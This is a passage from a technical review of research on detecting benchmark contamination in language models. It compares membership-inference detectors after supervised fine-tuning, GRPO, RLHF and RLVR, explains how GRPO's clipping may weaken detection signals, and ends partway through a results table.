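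After SFT, the contaminated models had a larger advantage on GSM8K and MBPP but gained almost nothing on the related benchmarks GSMPlus and HumanEval, whose questions had not leaked. We would expect this pattern if memorised questions had inflated the scores. After GRPO, the contaminated models also did better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, though by a smaller amount. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that GRPO drew something more general from the leaked questions, perhaps because those questions were good training data in exactly the format of the evaluation.

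The GSMPlus result is weaker evidence for that interpretation than the HumanEval result. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals may have an advantage on the edited versions, whereas HumanEval is not derived from MBPP.

On the maths tasks, the excess advantage on GSM8K over GSMPlus increased with model size after SFT but decreased with it after GRPO. The experiment covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, five copies of each question and rewards from simple rules, so RLHF with a learned reward model could behave differently.

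### Why these results are compatible

In the twin experiment, subtracting the twin's score removes most of the change in confidence that post-training causes, but perplexity and Min-K% include all of that change when an auditor uses them without a reference. The added variation can lower their AUC even if the model has forgotten nothing. VeilProbe depends on how the model continues a passage, which instruction tuning is meant to change. Perplexity, Min-K% and VeilProbe can therefore become less accurate on a model that still carries most of the trace of contamination.

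Attempts to extract memorised text also show that chat models can retain text they do not normally produce. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that chat models rarely reproduce training data under standard extraction methods. Yet researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on other data, so the text came from the model's earlier training.

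Dai and colleagues similarly found that training can greatly change what a model's outputs reveal while leaving the information in its internal states nearly the same. They measured how well a simple classifier and the model's own output layer could each predict a text's next tokens from those states. Across the forms of SFT and reinforcement learning they tested, training changed the classifier's performance by at most 0.10 nats and the output layer's by as much as 0.83.

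The benchmark gap can also return without the trace growing. Suppose that at the decisive step of the ducks question, a clean model favours a wrong number over the right one by 4 to 1. Contamination multiplies the odds of the right number by 1.5, which narrows the ratio to 4 to 1.5. If both models always choose the likelier number, both get the question wrong and their scores are equal. Now suppose that fine-tuning on similar problems triples the odds of the right number in both models. The clean model still favours the wrong number, by 4 to 3, but the contaminated model now favours the right one, by 4.5 to 4. The contaminated model's advantage in log-odds is 0.41 nats both before and after fine-tuning, but it changes the answer only afterwards. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not measure likelihoods, so it is unknown whether this happened in their models.

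## Contamination in supervised fine-tuning: what remains after reinforcement learning

When a benchmark leaks into SFT, the model trains directly on the answers, often several times and near the end of its training. To measure how much evidence this leaves, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on data that included the reference solutions to 64 MATH-500 problems. The loss detector's AUROC on those solutions rose from 0.49 before fine-tuning to 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two. Because this evidence is strong, SFT contamination is a good test of the claim that later training masks contamination.

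### Reinforcement learning after contaminated SFT

Wang, Li and colleagues ran such a test in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They used SFT and then GRPO to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model, which writes a long step-by-step solution before it answers. For SFT, they combined 10,000 clean examples with leaked questions, which were half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks. The other half served as non-members. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions to the leaked questions. Each leaked question appeared three times in the data and the model made five passes, so it trained on each one 15 times, many more than an accidental leak would usually cause. For GRPO, they used 4,096 other maths problems, which they had checked for overlap with the benchmarks.

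Most of the ten detectors scored the model's own responses. The exceptions were the "verbatim" detector, which measures how well the model completes a question from its first 80%, and CDD, which measures how similar the model's repeated answers are. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Detector | After contaminated SFT | After 64 GRPO steps | After 156 GRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
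| LiRA (simplified) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reference | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| CDD | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Zlib | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Verbatim | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Neighbour | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The detector that Wang and colleagues call LiRA uses one reference model instead of many. It divides the response's log-likelihood under the target model by its log-likelihood under the reference model, while the reference detector subtracts the two. Division may correct better for difficulty here. For example, if the target and reference models assign log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −0.2 to an easy response, and −0.3 and −0.6 to a hard one, the ratio is 0.5 for both responses, but the difference is 0.1 for the easy response and 0.3 for the hard one.

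After 64 steps of GRPO on clean data, average AUROC had fallen for all ten detectors. It rose in 10 of the 60 combinations of detector and benchmark, although Wang and colleagues write that it fell consistently "across all detection methods and benchmarks". The verbatim, CDD and neighbour detectors were close to chance from the start and lost less than 0.01 on average. Min-K%++ fell from 0.50 to 0.44, but this is not a loss of evidence, since 0.44 is further from chance. GRPO therefore had a large effect on the detectors that worked after SFT, while the rest had little signal to lose.

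Small benchmarks also make the averages noisy. Each of the two AIME sets has 15 members and 15 non-members, so chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.11. Together they account for 60 of the 1,244 questions but a third of the weight in every average. OlympiadBench is more reliable, with 337 questions in each group and a chance error of about 0.02. The loss detector's AUROC on it fell from 0.69 to 0.55, as large a drop as in the average, so the small sets did not create the effect.

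Longer GRPO training made contamination harder to detect, at least for the loss detector, Min-K% and LiRA. After 156 steps, the loss detector and Min-K% were at chance, although LiRA still reached 0.72. When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the loss detector fell from 0.85 to 0.68 after 64 steps and 0.59 after 156, while LiRA fell from 0.87 to 0.64 and then 0.55. Wang and colleagues note that developers often train reasoning models for much longer, running thousands of steps, and expect all existing detectors to end up near chance at that length.

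The drop in detection accuracy also depended on model size and subject. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 64 steps lowered the loss detector's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70, but LiRA's only from 0.88 to 0.85. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the non-scientific parts of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark that covers law, history and health. An auditor could still have identified most of those leaked questions. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the same model's loss AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54. GRPO trained only on maths, which might explain why the general knowledge questions remained so detectable.

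### Whether the model forgot the answers

The detectors' failure would matter less if GRPO had also made the model forget the leaked solutions. Wang and colleagues tested for such forgetting by comparing benchmark scores and by replacing GRPO with more SFT on clean data.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Clean SFT | Contaminated SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 points |
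| SFT, then GRPO on clean data | 40.5% | 45.6% | 5.0 points |

The reported 7.1 points of inflation remaining after GRPO come from comparing the contaminated model after GRPO with a clean model that had no GRPO. When both models have had GRPO, the difference is 5.0 points. The inflation therefore fell by about two-fifths, while the loss detector lost a little over half of its advantage over chance. For Llama, the inflation fell only from 7.4 to 6.3 points, and the loss detector lost about half of its advantage.

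The scores cover whole benchmarks, including the half of the questions that never leaked. If only the leaked questions benefited, the contaminated Qwen model's accuracy on them was still about 10 points too high after GRPO. Some forgetting may have occurred in that model, but the evidence of contamination faded faster than the benefit in both cases.

Four more passes of SFT on clean data did not have the same effect. The contaminated model's average score stayed at about 47.5%, and the detectors could still separate members from non-members. More training on other data was therefore not enough to hide the contamination, so Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GRPO's objective.

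### How clipping could close the gap

The theory concerns the model's loss on correct answers it generates. Let G be the average loss on non-members minus the average loss on members. After contaminated SFT, G is positive because the model is more confident when it answers questions it has trained on. If an update lowers the loss more on non-members than on members, G shrinks and the loss detector is less able to distinguish the two groups.

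For a question x, let Δₓ be the change in this average loss over one update, which the theory calls the drift. With a small step size η, the theorem gives

Δₓ ≈ −η · E[(1/T) Σₜ Ãₜ] + η · Cov(ℓ, Σₜ Ãₜ),

where ℓ is the loss of an answer before the update and T is its number of tokens. The quantity Ãₜ is how strongly the update pushes up token t, compared with the average push on all the tokens the model could have written there. The expectation and the covariance run over the model's correct answers to x.

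An update changes the probability of each token by a factor of about 1 + ηÃₜ, which directly lowers the loss on answers with a positive average push. This gives the formula's mean term. The update also changes how often the model writes each answer, which gives the covariance term. Suppose a model has two correct answers to the ducks question, a 30-token answer with a loss of 0.2 nats per token and a 10-token answer with a loss of 0.6. Both have a total log-probability of −6, so they are equally common and the average loss is 0.40. If an update makes the first answer 1.5 times as common as the second, the average falls to 0.36, before counting any change in the loss of either answer. If it makes the second answer 1.5 times as common as the first, the average rises to 0.44.

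The mean and covariance terms can cancel in RAFT, a simpler method than GRPO. RAFT samples several answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Here Ãₜ is 1 − p, where p is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from that point. If p is 0.9 for a member and 0.5 for a non-member, Ãₜ is 0.1 for the member and 0.5 for the non-member, so the mean term lowers the non-member's loss more and narrows the gap. The covariance term works in the opposite direction. Correct answers with a high loss tend to pass through points where success was unlikely, so RAFT reinforces them most and they become more common. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect is larger for non-members, whose correct answers vary more.

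Importance weights and clipping change the covariance. GRPO can update the model several times on the same batch of answers, so by the later updates the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. The importance weight ρ corrects for this by dividing a token's current probability by its probability when the answer was generated. Once ρ passes a limit, usually 1.2, clipping stops a correct answer from raising the token's probability further. An unlikely token can reach this limit, but a token that started at 0.95 cannot, because its probability would have to rise to 1.14.

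Clipping therefore mostly weakens updates to unlikely tokens, which are more common in correct answers with a high loss. The probability of these answers rises less than it would without clipping, so the model shifts towards correct answers that were already likely, and its average loss falls. The effect is smaller on members because most of their tokens are already close to certain after SFT, which leaves little to clip. Average loss therefore falls more on non-members, and the gap between the two groups narrows.

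If we ignore the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO also multiplies the update toward a correct answer by 1 minus the model's success rate on that question. With success rates of 0.8 on a member and 0.4 on a non-member, the factors are 0.2 and 0.6, which adds to the difference between the groups.

### Testing the explanation

If clipping is the cause, the same algorithm without clipping should preserve the evidence of contamination. Wang and colleagues trained the contaminated Qwen model in five ways and tested the loss detector each time. RAFT++ is RAFT with importance weights and clipping added.

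| Training after contaminated SFT | Clipping | Loss AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | no | 0.775 | +0.020 |
| RAFT++ | yes | 0.576 | −0.179 |
| RAFT++ | no | 0.744 | −0.011 |
| GRPO | yes | 0.613 | −0.142 |
| GRPO | no | 0.733 | −0.022 |

Both algorithms hid most of the contamination signal when they used clipping, but almost none of it when they didn't. After 156 steps, the loss AUROC was still 0.73 with RAFT, while GRPO had reduced it to chance.

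An important qualification is that the runs may have differed in length. Each lasted 64 steps or until "the step before the model collapses", and clipping exists partly to prevent such collapses. If the runs without clipping ended early, there were fewer steps in which contamination could become harder to detect. The results don't specify which runs ended early.

Because clipping affects entropy, the ablation also can't separate the covariance explanation from a simpler one, in which entropy falls so far that every response gets nearly the same score. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the upper limit on ρ lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), GRPO without clipping can restore entropy under spurious rewards if the model's predictions had already become very uneven.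 Removing the clip may therefore have preserved the evidence by keeping entropy up. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues find that changes in response length do not explain the concealment and suggest that entropy drives it.

The theory is weaker support than the ablation because its assumptions don't match the main experiment. It assumes a tabular setting, in which every context has its own parameters, so training on one question doesn't affect any other. In the main experiment, GRPO trained on neither the members nor the non-members, so in a tabular model the loss on both groups would have stayed the same and the AUROC could not have fallen. The effect of training on the clean problems must have generalised to the benchmark questions, which the theory doesn't account for.

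The theory assumes instead that reinforcement learning trains on the benchmark itself, members and non-members alike, which none of the experiments did. One variant added the members, but not the non-members, to the GRPO data. Compared with GRPO on clean data alone, the loss detector's score then fell more for Qwen (17 points rather than 14) but less for Llama (8 points rather than 17).

The small-step assumption is also doubtful for reasoning models, because the covariance term sums the per-token changes over a whole answer. If an update raises each token's log-probability by 0.001 on average, a 5,000-token solution becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, whereas the small-step formula gives a factor of 6. Clipping has no effect at the first update on a new batch, because ρ is 1 for every token until the model differs from the version that generated the answers.

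The theorem only splits the drift into two terms and does not determine which group's loss falls faster. The answer depends on the further claim that correct answers to non-members vary more in loss. For RAFT, Wang and colleagues infer from the experiment that the two terms cancel. The theory is best read as a plausible mechanism for the ablation result, and the claim that a broad class of reinforcement-learning methods hides contamination rests mainly on tests of GRPO and RAFT++.

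### Contaminated reasoning traces as the last step

These detectors can fail even without reinforcement learning. In a second setting, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already reason well, using only the leaked half of the benchmarks with step-by-step solutions, and did no further training. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning, and the AUROCs of the two strongest detectors from the earlier tests.

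| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Loss AUROC | LiRA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

After this fine-tuning, the models gave higher probabilities to their own responses, by a similar amount for members and non-members. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned a way of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, instead of memorising particular solutions. A question that needs a long solution can be solved in many ways, so a model trained on one solution need not reproduce it.

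If that is right, some of the higher scores may reflect real improvement. The comparison is with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on equally good solutions to other questions. Separate scores for the unleaked half would help to settle this. The gains also depended on training only on the leaked questions. When the training data also included clean examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53.7%, slightly below its original score.

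"Near random" fairly describes how well the detector works on a single question, but understates how well it works on a whole benchmark. On Minerva Math, with 136 questions in each group, the loss detector reached 0.67 for the Llama-based model, nearly five standard errors above chance. An auditor with comparable non-members could have shown that this benchmark leaked, though not which questions did.

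The result also seems to depend on long reasoning. On the non-scientific parts of MMLU-Pro, which need less of it, the loss detector scored 0.70 for the Llama-based model and 0.76 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored 0.57 for both models on LiveCodeBench.

Other evidence suggests that a model's own responses can reveal SFT contamination quite well if the model did not already reason in the style of the fine-tuning data. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions with step-by-step solutions, holding out a fifth of the set as non-members. Their detector uses the first 300 tokens of the model's response. It selects the tokens whose probability is below a high reference value, raises each shortfall to a power, and averages the results. With a reference of 0.9 and a power of 1, a token with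 probability 0.99 is ignored, tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 have shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is 0.2. Members, the questions used in training, get lower scores because the model's responses to them contain more near-certain tokens.

The detector's AUROC was 0.92, and it identified 47% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The model had no reinforcement learning after SFT, so the result agrees with the strong detection that Wang and colleagues saw before GRPO. The result may not hold after GRPO, because a model that is almost certain of every token leaves few shortfalls to measure.

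Zhang and colleagues also found that existing detectors failed when they scored only the question but worked well when they scored the question together with its training solution. Wang and colleagues scored generated responses, so their results provide little information about the likelihood of the training text itself. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, which scored given text, RLVR removed very little of the evidence. *WildTrace* reports a similar pattern for SFT text.

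### Memorised text after RLHF

The GRPO experiments were not RLHF in the strict sense, but an older study, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), did use RLHF. It tests a stronger form of survival, whether the model can still reproduce its SFT data. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on synthetic Python programs and then applied RLHF with different data. They counted a program as memorised if the model produced a near-copy of the rest when given the start, and a control model that had not trained on the program did not.

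The fine-tuned model had memorised 319 programs. After RLHF, 43% to 47% of them remained memorised, depending on β, the weight of the KL penalty. This is slightly less than half, although the abstract describes it as "the majority of cases".

The KL penalty mattered much more in a second test, which used invented file paths that looked like personal data. Before RLHF, the model reproduced them in 54.8% of its completions. The rate did not change with β at 0.5, but it fell to 46.8% with β at 0.1 and to 12.6% with β at 0.005. An auditor would therefore need to know how far RLHF moved the model, not only that it took place.

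These figures probably understate how much evidence of membership remained. To reproduce a text, the model has to rank nearly every correct token first, and one different choice early on can make the rest of the output diverge, even though the text's log-likelihood may hardly change. A likelihood-based detector could therefore still identify a program that no longer counts as memorised, although Pappu and colleagues did not test this.

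They also compared ways the same programs could enter training. After direct fine-tuning, the model memorised 17.6% of one set. When the programs served only as training data for the reward model and as prompts for reinforcement learning, it memorised 0.9%. With IPO, a close relative of DPO that trains directly on preference data, two Gemma models memorised 18.2% and 19.5%. The trace left by a benchmark solution that leaks into preference data may therefore depend heavily on the method of preference training.

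Reinforcement learning can even make memorised text easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models on about 1,000 factual questions that contained no email addresses. They then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Training raised the share of addresses recalled from 15.5% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.5% to 5% for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. When asked about invented people, Qwen3-8B never produced the addresses made up for them, so its increase was not simply the result of more guessing.

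The exact size of the increase is less certain, because Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint with the highest recall. The addresses also came from pretraining, not SFT. Still, these runs had no KL penalty, so we might have expected them to lose memorised text, given the file-path result. The difference could be due to the reward, which favoured recalling rare facts. That may also help a model recall addresses, whereas a reward for good code doesn't favour remembering a particular file path.

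### Contamination added to an instruction-tuned model

Instruction tuning may also come before the contamination, as when a company fine-tunes a finished assistant on its own data. If instruction tuning made a model's confidence uninformative in general, detectors should do worse on a fine-tuned instruct model than on a base model fine-tuned on the same texts. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Llama-3.2-3B and its instruct version in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*.

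Their detector, ICP-MIA, measures how much the model still has to learn about a text. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model for two passes and then trained it briefly on a mix of members and non-members. The loss fell by 0.37 on non-members but only 0.13 on members, which the model had already learned. An auditor usually can't train the model, so ICP-MIA puts an example in front of the text and measures how much the text's log-likelihood rises. The example may be a similar question with its answer or an altered copy of the text.

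Suppose such an example raises one answer's log-likelihood from −1.20 to −1.15 and another's from −1.60 to −1.20. The first rises by 0.05 and the second by 0.40, so the first answer looks more like a member. The auditor tries several examples for each text and keeps the largest rise.

The table compares the plain loss detector with the version that uses altered copies. The members are 80% of each dataset, and the non-members come from the remaining 20%. A classifier that used only word choice performed close to chance on all three datasets.

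| Fine-tuning data | ICP-MIA, base | ICP-MIA, instruct | Loss, base | Loss, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthcareMagic) | 0.763 | 0.942 | 0.708 | 0.770 |
| News summaries (CNN-DM) | 0.927 | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.929 |
| Medical instructions (MedInstruct) | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.904 | 0.907 |

ICP-MIA did better on the instruct model for two of the three datasets and slightly worse for the third. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to instruction tuning, which they think makes a model better at using examples in its prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss detector, which uses no examples, did at least as well on the instruct model every time. The two models may have learned the fine-tuning data to different degrees.

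At a 1% false-positive rate, ICP-MIA detected 17% of the medical conversations used for fine-tuning when training started from the instruct model, and 7% when it started from the base model. For the medical instructions, it detected 33% with the instruct model and 54% with the base model. Instruction tuning did not prevent detection of texts that the model trained on afterwards. The contaminated SFT was the last stage of training, so the comparison does not test whether ICP-MIA would still work after GRPO.

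## Contamination in reinforcement learning itself: little trace in likelihood, more in behaviour

A benchmark question can also leak into the reinforcement-learning stage, where it serves as a prompt with a checkable answer. The data doesn't have to include the worked solution that an auditor would normally score.

### Why the reference solution gains no probability

For a question q with reference solution y\*, SFT changes the model's parameters in the direction

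Σₜ ∇ log p(y\*ₜ | q, y\*₁, …, y\*ₜ₋₁),

which raises the probability of that solution token by token. GRPO instead samples G answers y₁, …, y_G from the model. Without clipping and the KL penalty, its update is

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where |yᵢ| is the length of answer i and Aᵢ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The reference solution y\* does not occur in this expression. The benchmark contributes only the question, which the model does not learn to predict, and the final answer, which the checker needs to set the rewards.

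Suppose the model writes four answers to the ducks question and two of them reach $18. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the values of A are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two correct answers, as the model worded them, more likely. It raises the probability of the reference solution only if that solution resembles them.

If all four answers are correct, every A is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that questions the model always or never solves therefore leave little trace.

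### A matched comparison with SFT

Dai and colleagues designed the RLVR run described earlier to match their SFT experiment on Qwen2-7B. The 64 MATH-500 members were a tenth of the 640 GRPO prompts. The model solved each problem, member or non-member, in some but not all of 32 attempts, so the members could produce non-zero updates. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.05 for putting an answer in the required format. Ten training steps covered the pool once, so steps 10 and 20 match one and two passes of SFT.

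| Training of Qwen2-7B | Loss AUROC | Min-K% AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Average accuracy on the pool rose from 54.9% during the first pass of reinforcement learning to 71.8% during the second, and 59 of the 64 members produced at least one non-zero update. Reinforcement learning also raised the loss on the reference solutions, by 0.24 nats after one pass and 0.56 after two, but almost equally for members and non-members. SFT, by contrast, lowered the loss by 0.16 nats more for members than for non-members.

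Membership was easier to see in the model's accuracy. Before training, the model answered 14.1% of members and 13.2% of non-members correctly. After training, it answered 17.0% and 8.8% correctly, so the gap widened from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The fall in accuracy on non-members contributed more to this change than the rise on members. This result is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, and its lower end is about the size of the gap before training.

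Two passes are few for reinforcement learning, which can return to the same question hundreds of times. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for up to 60 passes, drawing members and non-members from the MATH test set. The loss on the reference solutions gave AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.58, and subtracting the score the model had before reinforcement learning gave 0.51 to 0.57. Even long training on a question therefore left little evidence in the likelihood of its reference solution.

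### What the layers contain and what the output reveals

Contamination that leaves a weak signal in a model's output could still leave a strong one inside the model. Dai and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the next token of a reference solution can be predicted from each layer's vectors.

They first trained a linear classifier on a layer's vectors and compared its loss with that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. The reduction in loss is the layer's "decodable information". They then replaced the classifier with the model's own output layer and called the reduction "used information". If the baseline's loss is 6.0 nats, the classifier's 2.5 and the output layer's 3.0, the decodable information is 3.5 nats and the used information is 3.0. If training then raises the output layer's loss to 3.5 but leaves the classifier's at 2.5, the vectors contain as much information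 about the solution as before, but the output layer uses less of it.

RLVR had roughly this effect. It lowered used information at the final layer by 0.53 nats, compared with 0.13 after SFT, while decodable information changed by less than 0.03 nats at the layers measured up to the 24th. But the change was nearly the same for members and non-members. In the deep layers, the difference-in-differences was 0.002 nats for decodable information and 0.028 for used information, compared with 0.042 and 0.182 after SFT. RLVR had not stored extra information about the members' solutions in the model's internals, so better access to them would not have helped an auditor looking for the reference solutions.

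Reinforcement learning can produce a likelihood signal if the reward depends on the text itself. Dai and colleagues also studied ADRA+, a detection method that uses reinforcement learning to make a suspect model reconstruct candidate solutions. They applied it to a model that had already trained on the members through SFT. ADRA+ lowered used information by 0.18 nats less for members than for non-members on AIME problems, and by 0.20 nats less on another set of olympiad problems. The reward in ordinary RLVR depends only on the final answer, so it does not push the model to favour the members' text in this way.

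### Standard detectors on reinforcement-learning data

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark, RL-MIA, to test detectors on contamination that enters through reinforcement learning. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a corpus of about 46,000 maths problems and kept the other 15 as non-members. They also used two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle that are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining data: Knights and Knaves, where the solver works out which characters always lie, and SAT, where the solver finds values that make a logical formula true. Each kind had 50 members and 50 non-members.

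The detectors scored the model's own responses. Averaged over the four sets, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.53 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42, and ReCaLL, the best of the existing detectors, scored 0.59 and 0.54.

After contaminated SFT, GRPO weakened a detection signal that had been strong. Here the benchmark items entered through reinforcement learning itself, so these failures don't show that it erased a signal. Liu and colleagues also found little signal in generated responses, where likelihood and entropy scores had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.65.

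### CDD: near-copies of one answer

If reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers to the questions it trains on, an auditor might detect that narrowing without knowing the reference solution. An early detector based on this idea, CDD, comes from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*. It generates one answer by always choosing the likeliest token, called the greedy answer, and then samples 50 more at random. The score is

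peakedness = share of samples within α · l edits of the greedy answer,

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, l is the length of the longest sample (capped at 100) and α is 0.05. For the ducks question, if l is 100 and three of the 50 samples are within five edits of the greedy answer, the peakedness is 0.06. The threshold is 0.01, so even one near-copy is enough to flag a question.

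Dong and colleagues tested CDD on models they had fine-tuned on benchmark items, without reinforcement learning. CDD's AUROC was 0.76 for code and 0.85 for maths problems, compared with 0.49 and 0.70 for perplexity. But the clean cases came from models that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on other problems might also make answers more alike, so a model fine-tuned only on clean data would have been the right comparison.

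Dong and colleagues also applied a stricter version of CDD to ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF. It flagged 41% of HumanEval's coding problems, 11% of the same problems after translation and other changes, and none of a set of newer problems. They take this as strong evidence of contamination. But ChatGPT solved 72%, 47% and 8% of the problems in these sets, so CDD flagged a larger share of problems where ChatGPT solved more of them. A model can write the same short function repeatedly because the task is easy, even if it never saw the problem in training.

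In the tests by Tao and colleagues, CDD was at chance, with average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, probably because reinforcement learning rewards any correct solution, so the model has no single text to memorise. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned models with 70 to 410 million parameters and found that CDD's success depended on whether fine-tuning led to word-for-word memorisation. In most conditions CDD was at chance, even where simpler methods detected the contamination.

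### Self-Critique: asking for a different solution

Self-Critique, the detector that Tao and colleagues propose, tests whether a model can move away from its first solution. The auditor gets a greedy answer, shows it to the model and asks for a solution that uses different reasoning. The entropy at each token gives one sequence for the first answer, E₁, and another for the second, E₂. The score is

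cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (shorter length / longer length),

with zeros added to the end of the shorter sequence. A high score suggests contamination, because the model seems to have stayed with the same solution.

Suppose the first answer's entropies are (0, 1, 0, 0.5). If the second answer's are (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.98, and so is the score. If the second answer's are instead (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the similarity is 0.45 and the length ratio is 0.8, so the score is 0.36. The method compares entropies position by position, so it is sensitive to small shifts. If the second answer repeats the first after one extra opening word, its entropies might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), and the score would be 0. A shift would rarely reduce the score to 0 for longer answers, but it could still lower it.

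Self-Critique's average AUROC was 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on DeepSeek. Rewording the instruction in five ways made little difference, but performance fell to near chance when Tao and colleagues asked for an unusual solution without first showing the model its own answer. The method works without the full next-token distribution. On AIME 2025, its AUROC was 0.70 with the three most likely tokens at each position and 0.72 with the top 50.

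Tao and colleagues also tested preference training, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, and TDPO and RTO are methods that handle preferences token by token.

| Detector | PPO | DPO | TDPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
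| ReCaLL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Self-Critique | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The test in the PPO column is the closest to RLHF in the strict sense. Self-Critique did best with every training method, but ReCaLL, which uses likelihood, was within 0.04 of it on three of the four. Tao and colleagues don't report how many examples they used here or how they chose the non-members, so it is hard to know how reliable these differences are. If the detectors scored the models' own responses, as in the main tests, the results also provide little evidence about the preferred answers in the dataset, which DPO trains on directly.

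Contamination during pretraining can also hide contamination during reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on data that included half of the GSM8K test questions, which had probably leaked into its pretraining data as well. Self-Critique's AUROC was 0.59 on all the questions. It was 0.88 on the tenth with the weakest signs of pretraining contamination, judged by perplexity, and 0.54 on a random tenth. Selecting by perplexity may also have changed the mix of easy and hard questions, so pretraining contamination may not explain the whole difference.

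### Min-kNN Distance: several groups of similar answers

Reinforcement learning may leave a model with several standard solutions to a question instead of one. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and found that its answers to most training questions fell into two to four groups, each with similar reasoning.

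Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 answers and computes the edit distance between every pair, divided by the length of the longer answer. It finds each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the k smallest of these:

Min-kNN(x) = (1/k) · (NN₍₁₎ + … + NN₍ₖ₎),

where NN₍₁₎ is the smallest nearest-neighbour distance and k is usually 10. A low score suggests membership.

Suppose k is 2 and there are four answers, A to D. A and B are 0.1 apart, C and D are 0.3 apart, and every other pair is 0.7 apart. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the score is 0.1. The average over all six pairs is 0.53, which would hide the two groups. CDD would miss them too, because if A were the greedy answer, even B would be too far away to count as a near-copy.

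Min-kNN needs only the text of the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other detectors on the logic puzzles from RL-MIA, after training their own copies of the two models. The table also includes the scores that Tao and colleagues originally reported for Self-Critique.

| Model and puzzles | Perplexity | CDD | Self-Critique, original test | Self-Critique, later test | Min-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
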